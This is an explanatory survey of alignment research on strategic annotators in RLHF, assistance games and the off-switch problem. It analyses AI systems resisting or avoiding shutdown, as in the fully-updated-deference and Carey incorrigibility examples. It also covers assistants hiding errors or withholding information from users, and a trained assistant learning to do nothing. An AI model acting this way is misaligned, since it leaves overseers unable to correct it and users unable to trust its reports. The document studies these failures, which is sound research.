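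Strategic feedback can eliminate almost all the value that the system would otherwise provide. In a case adapted from their second proof, ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the system accepts weights of up to 10. One response is accurate, while the other is inaccurate but has an unusual format that nobody cares about and a trace of something that an eleventh annotator likes. The eleventh annotator falsely gives the format a weight of 10. If the second response scores slightly higher on format than the first does on accuracy, the system picks the second, which is worth almost nothing to anyone, including the eleventh annotator.

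This attack works because one annotator can claim as much weight as ten others combined. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined estimate separate rewards for different people or groups, including how strong their preferences are. Ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this can make it strategyproof. The proof assumes linear rewards, annotators who never choose at random, and the same mix of questions in training and in use. It also assumes that the system chooses between two responses with the probabilities the model has learned, instead of always giving the one with the higher score. Under these conditions, each person has a vote on each question and can't increase its weight.

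Real annotators choose somewhat at random, which makes exaggeration possible again. An annotator with a mild preference who answers honestly would pick the response they like better perhaps 60 per cent of the time. By picking it every time, they gain the influence of someone with a strong preference.

### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has. They do this by treating voting as a special case of RLHF.

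1. Treat each option in an election as a possible response. Each annotator values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and all the others at almost 0.
2. A strategyproof RLHF method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. The method must be a dictatorship, a rule limited to two fixed responses, or a random mixture of these.
3. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. The second choice is worth almost k in total, while each favourite is worth about 1.
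4. Any dictator picks their own favourite, so a mixture of dictatorships also delivers a total of about 1. A rule limited to two fixed responses does no better if there are many possible responses and the shared second choice is unlikely to be one of the two.

With ten annotators, the method would deliver a tenth of what was possible, because it almost never gives the compromise that all ten like.

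This worst case may be rare. *Algorithmic Impact* likewise proves that random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare when a few people care strongly and most people mildly want the opposite. But it found that random dictatorship lost only a limited share in all four sets of human choices it examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems. The paper computed welfare from linear preferences fitted to people's choices, so the result depends on how accurate those fits are. The fit for language-model responses reduced each response to 15 features.

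### A median over annotators

To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently, like separate sliders. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's answers most probable.)

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons.
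2. Put a margin of error around each set. The margin shrinks as the annotator judges more pairs.
3. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three annotators give warmth weights of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.4. Both the mean and the median are positive, so the system should be warm. If the third annotator claims a weight of −10, the mean becomes negative and the system turns cold, but the median stays at 0.2. With exact weights, using the median amounts to a majority vote on whether each feature is good or bad, so exaggeration has no effect.

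Because the weights are only estimates, the method is approximately strategyproof. If a median is close to zero, an error in the estimates can flip its sign, and an annotator can guard against this by exaggerating in the direction they really favour. With high probability, the gain from any misreport is at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features and κ is smaller when the annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies well. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The remaining exaggeration does no harm to the guarantee on average reward, which falls short of the best possible by at most roughly

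√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term falls as more annotators join, but the second rises. If we ignore the constants and the coverage, the two are equal when n = k³, which for 100 annotators means a million comparisons each. This is an upper limit, so the method might need far fewer, but the paper has no experiments that would show how many.

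The first term also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of annotators grows. The median does so if the annotators' weights are spread symmetrically, but not in general. If two-thirds of annotators give warmth a weight of 0.1 and the rest give it −2, the median is 0.1 and the average is about −0.6, however many people the developer asks. The system would be warm, which would make most people slightly better off and the others much worse off.

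The assumption of independent sliders is also hard to satisfy. It fails even for Ana and Ben, because the system has only two responses to choose from and the warmer one is less detailed.

### Paying for honest answers

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, economists' standard payment rule, charges each person for the loss their report causes everyone else. Without Ana, the system would give Ben the balanced response, worth 0.5 to him. If she lies and gets the dry response, she therefore pays 0.5 and is left with 0.25, whereas if she is honest she pays nothing and keeps 0.5.

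*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) develops payments for parties who each submit a reward model for training a shared language model. These payments could suit a few companies that fund a model together. They are less suited to annotators, who would have to state their whole reward function in units of money and agree to be charged. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because payments are often impractical.

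When nobody can check annotators' answers, peer prediction pays them according to how their answers relate to other people's, so that honest effort earns the most. The simplest version pays people for agreeing, which gives anyone who expects to be in the minority a reason to hide their view.

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this for comparisons by adding a penalty. Suppose an annotator compares P with Q. One peer compares a third response, R, with Q, and another peer compares R with P. Each verdict counts as +1 if the first-named response wins and −1 if it loses. The annotator receives

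(P against Q) × (R against Q) − (P against Q) × (R against P).

An annotator who prefers P to Q has some evidence that P is good and Q is bad, so they should expect R to do better against Q than against P. If they expect R to beat Q 70 per cent of the time and P 40 per cent of the time, an honest answer earns 0.6 on average and a lie earns −0.6. Honesty is an equilibrium, which means it earns the most on average if the other annotators are also honest. This is a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness.

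Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay people for agreement between whole rankings, compared pair by pair. Under their assumptions, honesty raises the chance of reaching any given level of payment, so it is also the better choice for people who dislike risk or who earn a bonus only above a threshold. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing scheme naturally gave this guarantee without strong assumptions.

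| Scheme | What each person reports | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | A full reward function | Values in money, and the power to charge people |
| Earliest peer prediction | One answer | A designer who knows what everyone believes before seeing the question |
| Bayesian truth serum | An answer and a prediction of other people's answers | People willing to make the predictions |
| Multi-task schemes | Answers to a batch of tasks | Tasks that all look alike in advance |
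| *Carrot and Stick* | One comparison | Linked pairs, and a shared underlying order of quality |
| Ranking agreement | A ranking | Several people judging the same pairs, and a shared underlying order of quality |

Annotators plausibly share a ranking of quality when they judge whether code is readable, but this is much less plausible for contested moral or political questions, where a payment based on agreement can penalise an honest minority. Peer prediction also assumes that people care only about the payment, but a person who wants to change the model may accept a lower payment to do so.

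### Evidence of strategic feedback

The evidence that annotators misreport for strategic reasons is thin. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove what a strategic annotator could gain, but did not observe any annotators behaving this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that annotators may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated, but bases this on their incentives. For most paid annotators, the incentive is probably weak, because they don't know how the developer will combine their answers and each is one of hundreds or thousands. Organised groups of users have more to gain, because they will go on using the product they rate.

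Carelessness is better documented than strategic answering. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and found that annotators' inconsistencies systematically leaned in particular directions, so they would not simply average out. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked.

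*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) reports substantial mislabelling in a public Anthropic dataset and better results after removing the suspect labels. A suspect label could be a mistake, a lie or an honest minority view, and each calls for a different response.

Annotators who paste in a language model's verdict are saving effort, as careless annotators do, but their answers can look excellent. Two people who consult the same model will agree more often than two honest people, so paying for agreement would reward the copying. A ban on this, like NVIDIA's for HelpSteer3, is hard to enforce when people work remotely.

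A developer could look for the following patterns.

| Cause | If the same pair comes up again | Agreement with other annotators | Useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The answer often changes | Low on most topics | Pairs with an obvious answer |
| Pasted verdicts | The answer rarely changes | High, especially with one model's verdicts | Compare answers and working times with that model's verdicts |
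| Strategy | The answer rarely changes | Low on the topics the person wants to influence | Ask again when the answers won't train anything |

Removing inconsistent annotators would not remove the strategic ones. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, a strategic annotator gives the same answers as an honest person with different preferences would, so nobody can tell the two apart from their answers alone.

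## Treating the user as a partner who knows the goal

A strategic annotator misreports because the system also serves people who want something else. If a system serves one person and its only aim is to get them what they want, they have no reason to mislead it and some reason to help it understand. An assistance game is a mathematical model of this arrangement.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the game under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Its two players are a person, H, and an assistant, A. The game consists of:

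- states s, which both players see
- a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities, which give the next state from the current state and both actions
- a parameter θ, which stands for the person's goal and which only the person sees
- one reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which both players receive
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

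A pair of policies is worth its joint return,

J(π_H, π_A) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ)],

where the sum runs over time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the expectation averages over the possible goals as well as over chance. The person's policy can depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far.

In the game, the robot shares the person's reward without copying the person's desires. A robot that watches somebody make coffee every morning could infer a reward for drinking coffee, but in the game it earns its reward when the person gets coffee, not when it drinks coffee itself.

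In RLHF, the person scores behaviour from outside the task, and the policy maximises the reward fitted to those scores as if it were the goal. In an assistance game, the person acts in the same environment as the assistant, and everything they do is evidence about the goal, θ. The assistant keeps a probability for each possible goal, rather than settling on one estimate, and chooses the action that does best on average under those probabilities.

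### Asking or acting

Suppose the user has one of two possible goals, and the assistant gives goal 1 a probability of 0.7. Acting on the right goal has a payoff of 1, and acting on the wrong one has a payoff of −1. Asking the user reveals the goal but reduces the payoff by 0.1.

- Acting on goal 1 is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
- Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The assistant should ask. If it gives goal 1 a probability of p, acting without asking has an expected payoff of 2p − 1, which exceeds the 0.9 it would get from asking once p passes 0.95. In general, if asking reduces the payoff by c, the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 1 − c/2, so a reduction of 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.75.

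RLHF can get this case wrong. Suppose annotators compare a response that acts on goal 1 with a response that asks, and 70 per cent of them have goal 1. Acting is worth 1 to those annotators and −1 to the rest, while asking is worth 0.9 to everyone. If all annotators reliably pick the response worth more to them, acting wins 70 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, even though its average value is 0.4 and asking's is 0.9. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that training for highly rated single responses discourages clarifying questions.

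Asking isn't always the best choice in the game either. If the person can correct a wrong action, and the mistake lowers the payoff by only 0.2 in total, acting at once has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94.

### From two players to one

To solve the game from the assistant's side, the designer first fixes a human model, which gives the probability of each human action for each goal. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment, and the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent acts without seeing the whole state. The hidden part is θ, and the person's actions are clues to it. After each one, the assistant applies Bayes' rule:

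new P(θ) is proportional to old P(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

Suppose a person with goal 1 reaches for the hammer 80 per cent of the time, and a person with goal 2 does so 30 per cent of the time. If the person reaches for it, the probability of goal 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.56/(0.56 + 0.09) = 0.86. Acting is now worth 0.72, so the assistant should still ask.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that even the search for the best pair of policies reduces to a POMDP. In the reduction, a coordinator who doesn't know θ tells the person, before each move, which action to take for every possible θ. The coordinator can then work out what each action reveals about θ. The hidden state needs only one value for each combination of world state and θ, because θ is the only private information. This makes the problem exponentially easier than the general case of two cooperating players with private information.

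The reduction assumes that someone can program both the person and the assistant, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible. It describes the best the two could achieve if they agreed on a strategy beforehand.

### Teaching and interpretation

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from them has a reason to act differently. In an example from the same paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. The robot assumes the person will make whatever is worth most to them in their own turn.

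| The person makes | Worth | The robot infers | The robot makes | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is somewhere below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

The person gives up 0.02 in their own turn to gain 4.1 in the robot's. In equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, and a robot that accounts for this will infer that θ lies in that range rather than that the person is exactly indifferent.

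The team also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random rewards. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, while a teaching demonstration visited the other good areas too. The robot performed better on its own after the teaching demonstration.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how teaching and interpretation reinforce each other. In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

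Suppose the robot gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2. A literal robot assumes that the person ignores the robot when choosing a move, so it expects somebody who wants the tall shape to start at the side half the time. If the person places a block at the side, the probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. This is below one half, so the robot completes the tall shape, as it also does if the person starts on top. Somebody who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it. The same happens whenever the starting probability of the wide shape is below 1/3.

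Now suppose the person expects the literal robot to make occasional mistakes. If they want the tall shape, they should start on top, because that makes the goal clear to the robot. A pragmatic robot, which expects the person to reason this way, can conclude that a block at the side means they want the wide shape. Both orders work equally well for the tall shape, so the person loses nothing by starting on top.

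The pragmatic robot gains only if people really do teach. With the same starting probability of 0.2, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side. In this example, it does better overall only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that pragmatic robots are worth having even when the human model is inaccurate, because they respond more to what the person does. This helps the person who wants the wide shape, but it makes the robot less useful to the others.

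Their theorem covers "action-separable" games, in which every goal has a signal that can be sent without penalty and that nobody with another goal would choose. One round of this reasoning then gives an optimal pair of policies. The computation grows only in proportion to the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions.

The theorem also assumes an almost perfectly rational person. In the block example, the advantage of starting on top comes entirely from the literal robot's mistakes. It is 0.44 if that robot's choice sharpness is 1, but if the sharpness is 10, it is only 0.0025, an advantage few people would notice.

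### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier work had solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400. In it, a person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to a block adds 1 to both players' scores, and each incorrect change subtracts 1.

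The team first tried PPO, which developers often use for RLHF. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate recorded players. The table shows the results on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Goal completed | Human actions | Share of the goal built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
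| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO failed because the reward was a poor guide to whether the assistant had done well, since it also depended on the person's actions and a sensible guess about the plan could still turn out wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that changing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The best version counted only the assistant's own blocks and gave it an extra incentive to place the right ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this alters the original game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

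AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible continuations. AlphaZero knows the rules of the game, so it can work out the result of every move. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs:

1. promising actions for the assistant
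2. the expected future reward
3. the probability of each type of block at each location in the plan
4. the probability of each possible human action.

The search draws human actions from the fourth output and averages rewards over the third. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In training, the network learns its predictions from the actual plans and human actions, which are much clearer signals than the reward. Switching off the search after training didn't change the results, so the improvement over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

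The choice of human model also affected how helpful the assistants were. The team compared eight models, using 18 recorded sessions with five players. After ten minutes of building alone, real players had completed 80 per cent of the house. Models trained to maximise the reward completed at least 99 per cent in that time and predicted people's actions badly. The best pure imitation models predicted actions well but completed only 41 per cent. Combining imitation with search raised completion to 75 per cent, with nearly the same predictive accuracy. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models were the least helpful across the full set of human models.

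### The study with real participants

Sixteen people each built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in varying order. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, when a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it broke the other wrong ones.

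The study is good evidence that the method can work with people outside its training data, although the sample was small and the task had a goal that a computer could check exactly. It isn't evidence that assistance games beat RLHF, because it didn't include an RLHF assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF annotators would have had to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, which mean little in isolation.

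### How well an efficient algorithm can do

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simpler, repeated game. In each round, the person has a private goal and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward.

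A pair of policies consists of one rule that maps each goal to a human action and another that maps each human action to an AI response. With ten goals, five human actions and 20 responses, there are 5^10 × 20^5 pairs, or about 3 × 10^13, so trying them all is impractical for all but very small games.

However, the problem has a helpful structure. The assistant attaches one response to each human action, and the person then picks the action that works best for their goal. Adding another response helps less when the existing ones already serve most goals. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular, and efficient algorithms can reach at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of their maximum. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to design learning algorithms for both players. If the best pair of policies would average a reward of 0.9 per round, the players' average reward approaches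 at least 0.57.

Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the shortfall per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP. That would mean a large class of problems have fast randomised algorithms, which most computer scientists believe they don't. This limit applies only to the worst case, so an algorithm could do much better on ordinary games.

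The assumptions are more restrictive than the factor. The person also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm. The assistant has to see the true reward after every round, but a real user can usually give only an opinion of the result, which could be too favorable if the user misses an error. And the sequence of goals must be fixed before play, which rules out an assistant that changes what the person wants, as in the example of piano practice and short videos.

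### Does the game remove the incentive to deceive?

Laidlaw and colleagues say that it does, because the assistant's performance depends on the person's true reward, not on their feedback. In the earlier sales data example, hiding an error won more approval than fixing it. In an assistance game, each action earns its true value to the user. Hiding the error earns −5, however good the log looks, and fixing it earns 8, so the assistant should fix it.

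That argument holds in training, where the designer computes rewards from a known θ. When the assistant works for a real person, it has only its probabilities for θ, which depend on its model of the human and the set of possible goals. If either is wrong, the incentive can return.

Suppose the assistant starts out 90 per cent sure that the user wants accurate data, with a 10 per cent chance that the user only wants a clean log. Twice, an error stays out of the log and the user accepts the work. In its model of the user, the assistant wrongly assumes that the user can see the errors. It therefore expects a user who wants accurate data to accept such work 10 per cent of the time, and one who only wants a clean log to accept it 90 per cent of the time. After the first acceptance, the two goals are equally likely. After the second, the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the user only wants a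 clean log, so it has a reason to hide the next error. Its reasoning is correct except for the assumption about what the user can see.

A similar problem arises when the system considers too narrow a set of possible goals. A goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the person does, and Bayes' rule shifts the probability to whichever remaining goal fits the person's behavior least badly. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell described a study of systems that assume people care about only a few things. These systems became overconfident about what people wanted and disobeyed them more often than they should have.

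Even with a correct model and the right goals, an assistant can have a reason to withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. It defines an action as interfering if another action would have had the same effects but given the person more information, and it finds three incentives for such actions.

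- The assistant knows something the person doesn't and has no better way to communicate it. It might blank out part of a display as a signal.
- The person acts only for immediate reward, and the assistant wants to learn their preferences. Hiding the prices of two dishes, for instance, shows which one the person would rather eat.
- The person makes mistakes, and more information would lead to more of them.

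A small example shows the third incentive. Option X is better than option Y by either 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the person has a choice sharpness of 1. Without more information, they judge the gap by its average of 4 and pick X 98 per cent of the time. If they learn that the gap is 1, they pick X 73 per cent of the time. Telling them the true gap doubles their average loss from mistakes, from 0.07 to 0.14. An assistant that shares their goal would therefore withhold the true gap.

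Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though with more uncertainty. This distinction may not reassure real users, who don't know the policy. The first incentive is less serious than it sounds, because some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when we judge the assistant's policy as a whole. The second disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they prefer.

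### Obstacles to use with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a chatbot this way. Messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task.

The first obstacle is that nobody can list the possible goals. A house plan is a grid of blocks, so a network can give a probability for each location, but a request for help with a letter has no such structure. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) say in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing methods of solving assistance games therefore don't carry over to open-ended conversation. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to approximate each step without any training.

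1. The model writes several guesses about what the user means and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It proposes responses and scores each one against every guess.
3. It proposes questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much better its response would be after each answer.
4. It asks if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question, and otherwise acts.

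The team tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the unstated preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50 per cent, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR appropriately asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer.

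REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can stop asking too soon. In the example with two goals, suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure of goal 1, each question reduces the reward by 0.01, and answers are right 90 per cent of the time. One contrary answer would lower the assistant's confidence to 68 per cent, so it would still act on goal 1, and REVOIR would find no benefit in asking. But two contrary answers in a row would change the assistant's choice. Asking once, and again only if the first answer is contrary, raises the expected reward by about 0.05, even after subtracting 0.01 for each question.

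Better general reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when they were set to reason for longer. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three vision-language models to ask for clarification when they were unsure which object a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to ask suitable questions when they were unsure.

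The second obstacle is the model of the human user. REVOIR's results come from simulated users, although human annotators agreed with the simulator about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes details from a complete specification and trains an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user with limited patience. It goes further than REVOIR by also comparing the trained assistant with the original model in sessions with real people, who each try to convey six target images.

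Other projects adopt only part of the game. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) puts a numerical penalty for asking a question into the prompt, so that one model can learn when to ask at different penalties. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant over whole conversations with a simulated user, but the reward is the average rating for each turn, so the assistant still learns to win approval.

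The third obstacle is the reward. In Minecraft, a program can count how many blocks are wrong. In coding, a developer can keep some tests hidden from the simulated user, so fooling the user earns no reward. For advice or an essay, the reward would have to come from a language model acting as judge. The assistant would then be optimising a learned score again, and it could gain from any mistake the judge makes.

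## Whether uncertainty about its goal makes a system accept correction

An assistant that is unsure of its user's goal has a reason to ask before it acts. The same uncertainty may give it a reason not to disable its off switch. A system with a fixed goal usually has an incentive to disable the switch, because it can't reach the goal once somebody has switched it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people stop or change it.

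### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this idea in a very small assistance game. A system is considering one action, which is worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the system has only a probability distribution for it. Both players receive the same payoff, and the system moves first. It can:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, which is worth U
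- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and waiting. The person then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the system off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person never makes a mistake and allows the action only when U is positive. Deferring is then worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. This is at least as good as either acting or stopping for every value of U, and so also on average. Deferring is strictly better on average if the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

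Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average value when good, and let L be the probability that it is bad times its average loss when bad. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G, so deferring beats the better of the other two options by the smaller of G and L.

Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one is worth −20, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε. The person's mistakes reduce the expected value of deferring by 10ε if the action is good, because the person might block it, and by 20ε if the action is bad, because the person might allow it.

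| | 60% chance that the action is good | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 7 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 − 14ε | 9 − 11ε |
| The system defers if ε is below | 0.43 | 0.18 |

A system that is 99 per cent confident that its action is good defers only if the person errs less than 2 per cent of the time. If the system is certain, deferring to a person who never errs is worth exactly as much as acting, and any chance of error makes acting better.

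The result also requires the person's decision to depend on U. If a coin toss decided whether to switch the system off, deferring would be worth half as much as acting, so either acting or stopping would be at least as good as deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a shutdown to a lightning strike, which gives the system no information about whether its action was good.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With a choice sharpness of 0.1, the person in the example allows the good action 73 per cent of the time and the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 3.4 in the first column, so the system still defers, but 6.3 in the second, so it acts. For a system whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

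σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

The slope measures how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides the system's best guess. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty, and the second is the loss corrections would cause if they were unrelated to U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the system's choice depends on only five statistics.

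### Fully updated deference

A system tolerates fewer human errors as it becomes more confident about its goal, so one that keeps learning may eventually stop deferring to humans. Arbital's online reference article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the problem starts sooner, because a system that expects to learn more later has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

In its example, a system considers three possible goals and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it concludes that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely. The values below are illustrative.

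| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two remaining goals | 0.4 |
| Shut down and let people pursue the right goal | 0.7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 1.0 |

The system accepts shutdown if the last option is unavailable, even though it could be more effective than people. If that option is available, the system resists, even with a 25 per cent chance of learning the wrong goal and achieving nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. A system with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide.

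Arbital largely accepts the natural reply that a system no longer needs correcting once it has learned the right goal. But it points out that the system needs starting beliefs from which the available evidence reliably leads to what people value. Arbital reported in 2017 that no known formal proposal for this had survived criticism. The off switch would matter much less if designers could supply such beliefs, but without them the system may become confident in the wrong goal, which is when people most need the switch.

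Permanent uncertainty wouldn't solve this. Several goals can explain the same behaviour, so some uncertainty would remain however much the system observed. But a system has a reason to defer only if it could learn something from the person's decision. It averages over goals that no evidence can distinguish, and then behaves as if it had a single fixed goal.

A system can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. It could interpret an order to stop as a comment on the colour.

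The objection is strongest against a system that plans far ahead, can evade shutdown and has other ways to learn what people want. A system that lacks any of these would still have a reason to defer while it is learning, and designers are most likely to find their mistakes during that period.

### When the system's model is wrong

A programming error can remove a system's incentive to defer from the start. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person giving the orders knows which value is correct. In 10 per cent of cases, a sign error in the system's reward function makes it value the risky plan at 54 when the true value is −50.

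The faulty system believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky plan whatever the person orders. It also ignores an order to shut down partway through, because continuing is better under every goal it considers. The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever they do.

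Carey then tries several repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Program the system to obey every shutdown order | The person can earn 0.9 on average |
| The same, but the system can avoid the situation in which the order works | The faulty system avoids it, and the person loses on average |
| Add a large reward for shutting down | The system shuts down even when it is working properly, which is worth nothing |
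| Pay the system, on shutdown, what it expected to earn by continuing | Works if avoiding the switch has a small cost, but fails if it brings a small benefit |

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the whole reward function and all the starting beliefs being correct. The off-switch game allows a designer to add such a component, but this repair fails because the faulty system has a reason to get around the component. Making the system uncertain about its goal was meant to remove that reason.

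### The price of obedience

Always obeying can also lead to worse results, because people make mistakes. In the example with a 90 per cent chance that the action is good, deferring to a person who errs 30 per cent of the time is worth 5.7, while acting without deferring is worth 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that nobody should show an off switch to a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

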